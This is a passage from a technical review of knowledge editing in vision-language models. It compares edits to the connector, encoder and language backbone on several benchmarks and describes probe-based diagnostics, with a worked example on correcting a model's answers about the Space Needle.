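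| Measure, % | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 98.5 / 100 | 98.7 / 100 | 99.4 / 100 |
| Image generality | 25.1 / 63.4 | 22.6 / 70.3 | 22.5 / 62.4 |
| Text locality | 93.0 / 75.7 | 93.6 / 79.8 | 96.7 / 91.3 |
| Multimodal locality | 77.7 / 84.2 | 78.2 / 84.4 | 73.2 / 82.7 |
| Factual questions about the picture | 16.0 / 14.1 | 20.6 / 15.6 | 20.7 / 17.4 |

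These results go against the rule. The connector edits usually failed on a new picture of the same thing, and they did more damage to answers about other pictures. The number of weights edited doesn't explain the difference, at least in the smaller Qwen model, where the researchers changed 27 million in the connector and 25 million in the language layer. The connector edits did better on factual questions about the picture, as in MC-MKE, but only by two to five points.

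On VLKEB's named entities, by contrast, connector edits carried over to new pictures more than 97% of the time. The main reason may be that two nadaswarams can look quite different, while two photos of the Space Needle show the same building. The average similarity between the pictures used for editing and the new ones, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.756 in the cultural dataset and 0.853 in VLKEB. Photos of a landmark are more like the VLKEB cases, though a night photo or a close-up may not be.

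The connector's advantage on follow-up facts also depends on the model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning the vision side raised scores on questions about the new entity by 14 points in LLaVA-1.5, but by less than two points in MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL.

### Editing several modules together

An editor can also avoid choosing a single site. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *M2Edit*, change one layer in each of the three parts of the model. Their dataset contains three types of knowledge:

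- Entity edits change what the picture shows, for example from a capybara to a koala.
- Relation edits change a fact about the pictured entity, for example Francis Bacon's profession from scientist to actor.
- Action edits change what someone in the picture is doing, for example from running to sitting.

Zhou and colleagues first used causal tracing on BLIP-2, adding noise to the image. They divided the backbone's layers into four parts and found entity knowledge concentrated in the first part, relations in the second and actions in the third. It makes sense for relations to come after entities, since a model has to identify Francis Bacon before it can recall his profession. But the questions for the three types are also worded differently, which could shift the locations, and traces based on image noise have misled researchers before.

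Their editor, MLE, doesn't use the traces directly. It chooses layers by trial:

1. It sorts the training examples into 50 clusters and takes a central example from each.
2. For each central example, it tries combinations of one backbone layer, one encoder layer and one connector layer. It keeps the combination with the highest harmonic mean of reliability, text generality, image generality and locality.
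3. For a new edit, it finds the most similar central example and uses the same layers.
4. It changes one matrix in each of those layers, first in the backbone, then in the encoder and then in the connector.

The weight change extends MultEdit's formula to several examples of the same fact:

W = (λW′ + Σ zᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Each example i has its own key kᵢ and desired output zᵢ.

Searching every combination of layers takes a lot of compute. A model with 32 backbone layers, 39 encoder layers and 12 connector layers has 14,976 combinations of one layer from each, so 50 central examples would require about 750,000 trial edits. The order of the edits may also be a problem, because the backbone edit uses a key from the old image features, which the encoder edit then changes. If the key moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the backbone edit has only 80% of its intended effect, and the later edits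 have to supply the rest.

The table shows reliability and image generality in BLIP-2, in percent. ROME always edits the sixth layer of the backbone.

| Method | Entity | Relation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80.4 / 58.8 | 69.2 / 32.5 | 93.7 / 52.5 |
| MEND | 90.7 / 67.4 | 80.4 / 55.3 | 98.2 / 51.4 |
| MLE | 93.2 / 76.2 | 88.4 / 64.1 | 99.2 / 60.4 |

MLE generalises better to new pictures than ROME or MEND, but joint editing may not be the only reason. MLE also chooses its layers for each kind of case and may fit several examples at once, while ROME does neither. MLE's lead over MEND shrinks in larger models, to between 0.3 and 1.4 points in a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. When Zhou and colleagues made 500 edits together in BLIP-2, MLE's reliability on entities fell to 65.9%.

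They also tested each module alone. Editing only the backbone worked better than editing only the encoder or only the connector for all three types of knowledge. Its lead was smallest for entities, which gives the rule some support, since those edits change what a picture shows. But its lead was largest for actions, which are also visible. Zhou and colleagues did not report edits to pairs of modules, so it isn't clear whether editing the backbone and connector together would work as well as editing all three.

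### Finding where an answer goes wrong

The simplest diagnostic is to ask the model for the entity's name. A further check, from the cultural study, is to word the same factual question in three ways. Gemma 3 12B answered 43.1% correctly when the question named the thing and had no image, and 45.2% when it had both the name and the image. Accuracy fell to 26.8% when the image remained but a phrase such as "this wind instrument" replaced the name. Accuracy therefore dropped because the model had to identify the thing from the image, not because the image distracted it.

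If the model gives the wrong name, the encoder may have lost the detail that distinguishes the two towers, or later parts may have failed to use it. Recent studies of counting, charts and diagrams separate these cases with probes trained on a model's internal states. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a probe to detect a black stone at each position of a board, then adds up the detections to get a "hidden number". It defines two errors:

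vision gap = | hidden number − true number |

language gap = | hidden number − model's answer |

Suppose a board has 60 stones, the probe counts 59 and the model answers 50. The vision gap is 1 and the language gap is 9, so most of the error arises after the encoder. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) also compares a probe on the encoder's output with the model's final answer, using grids.

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, combined probes with swaps between images. They asked three models for the positions of points in simple scatter plots, the distances between them and similar quantities. Probes recovered the positions from the vision encoder with 100% accuracy in all three models, even though the models often gave wrong coordinates. In LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy dropped sharply inside the language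 backbone. Supplying the correct coordinates in text substantially improved the answers of the two weaker models, so Tartaglini and colleagues place the main fault in the handover from vision to language.

Each swap copied encoder states from one run of a model to another run with the same question but a different plot. Copying only the patches that covered the points always switched the answer to the other plot's answer at the first layer, where this amounts to changing the picture. It worked less often in deeper layers, because the information had spread to other patches.

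A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL on diagrams of shapes joined by arrows. The model was only 53.9% accurate on the direction of an arrow, where chance is 50%, although probes could detect the direction in its internal states. To test which signals the model uses, they replaced the states at informative positions with an average state, then did the same at random positions. In the encoder, replacing the informative positions lowered accuracy on the shape of a node by up to 55.7 points more than replacing random ones, but the difference for arrow direction was less than one point. That small difference is weak evidence that the model ignores the arrow signal, because its accuracy was already near chance and had little room to fall.

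Their encoder result for arrow direction is also weak, because they scored each layer by its best patch. With 200 test images per layout, some patches will beat 50% by luck. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) recommends comparing probes with control tasks, such as predicting random labels, and warns that a fall in probe accuracy between layers doesn't measure how much information was lost.

Because probes are imperfect, *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on the share of errors in which the model encoded the evidence but did not use it. For attributes such as colour, material and shape, it concludes that unused evidence is the main cause of errors.

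These findings apply only partly to named entities. The position of a point or the direction of an arrow is visible in the picture, but the city where the Space Needle stands is not. A probe trained to output "Seattle" for photos of the tower would probably succeed, but the city would have come from the training labels. A probe should therefore predict the building's identity and be tested on photos not used in training, including photos of lookalikes such as the CN Tower. The chart studies also can't show how often encoders lose the fine details that distinguish such towers.

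When a model fails to recognise the Space Needle in a photo, swapping encoder states can help locate the fault. An experimenter can take a second photo in which the model names the tower correctly, with the tower in the same part of the frame, and copy the encoder states at the tower's patches into the failing run. If the model then names the tower, the backbone can use good features and the fault lies in the first photo's features. If a probe already identifies the tower from the first photo's features, the fault more likely lies in how the connector or the backbone uses them.

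### Choosing a site for the Space Needle

Three questions separate the main cases.

| "What building is this?", with the photo | "Which city is the Space Needle in?", typed | "Which city is this building in?", with the photo | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| CN Tower | Seattle | Toronto | Recognition |
| Space Needle | Portland | Portland | Stored fact |
| Space Needle | Seattle | Portland | Using the identity to recall the fact |

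**The model mistakes the Space Needle for the CN Tower.** The edit should teach the name "Space Needle", not the city, because the model already knows which city the Space Needle is in. If a probe can't distinguish the two towers from the encoder's output, that favours an encoder edit in principle, although the few direct tests of encoder edits on single answers have had poor results.

If the probe can tell them apart, the choice of site depends on the purpose of the edit. The MC-MKE results support editing the connector when the model must also get the city, height and architect right. The cultural study and the single-module tests in M2Edit support editing the backbone when the main aim is to get the right name, particularly for pictures that look different from the edited one.

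Whichever site the editor chooses, the model should still name the CN Tower correctly in real photos of it, and should answer "Seattle" when asked which city the Space Needle photo shows. After a connector edit, the editor should also ask unrelated questions about the same photo, because most connectors don't take the question as input, so the edit can change any answer about that photo. After a backbone edit, the main risk is that the model confuses the two towers in text-only questions, so the editor should type "What is the CN Tower called?" and check that the answer isn't "Space Needle".

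The edit may also depend on the background. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* tests this by changing only the background in pictures of birds. The equivalent test here would show the Space Needle against a different sky or skyline, and the CN Tower against the original background.

**The model recognises the tower but places it in Portland.** It also answers the typed question wrongly, so the editor has to change the backbone. MC-MKE's results agree, and its locality scores are a reason to use MEND or a similar editor instead of heavily fine-tuning the last layer. Including the tower's name in the edit is safer than relying on the photo alone. Fu and colleagues found that when a model only weakly recognised a pictured bird, their editor selected neurons that had little to do with the species, and the answers could stay wrong with or without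 the picture.

The editor should first test the edit with the photo, since a change made through text may not carry over to questions asked with an image. Next, they should ask which city other buildings are in, with and without pictures, to make sure "Seattle" hasn't become the answer for every building. The model should also still call the tower the Space Needle and give the same answers as before about its height and architect.

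**The model can name the building and state its city but doesn't combine the two.** MC-MKE leaves out such cases. Rewriting the city in the backbone would replace a fact that is already right, and a recognition edit would add a name that the model already gives. Asking the model to name the building before it answers takes less work than an edit, so it is a better first step. If that isn't enough, the next option is to train the backbone on the question with the photo, or to use an editor such as DualEdit, by Shi and colleagues. The key test is then whether the model still answers "Toronto" when asked the same question about the CN Tower.
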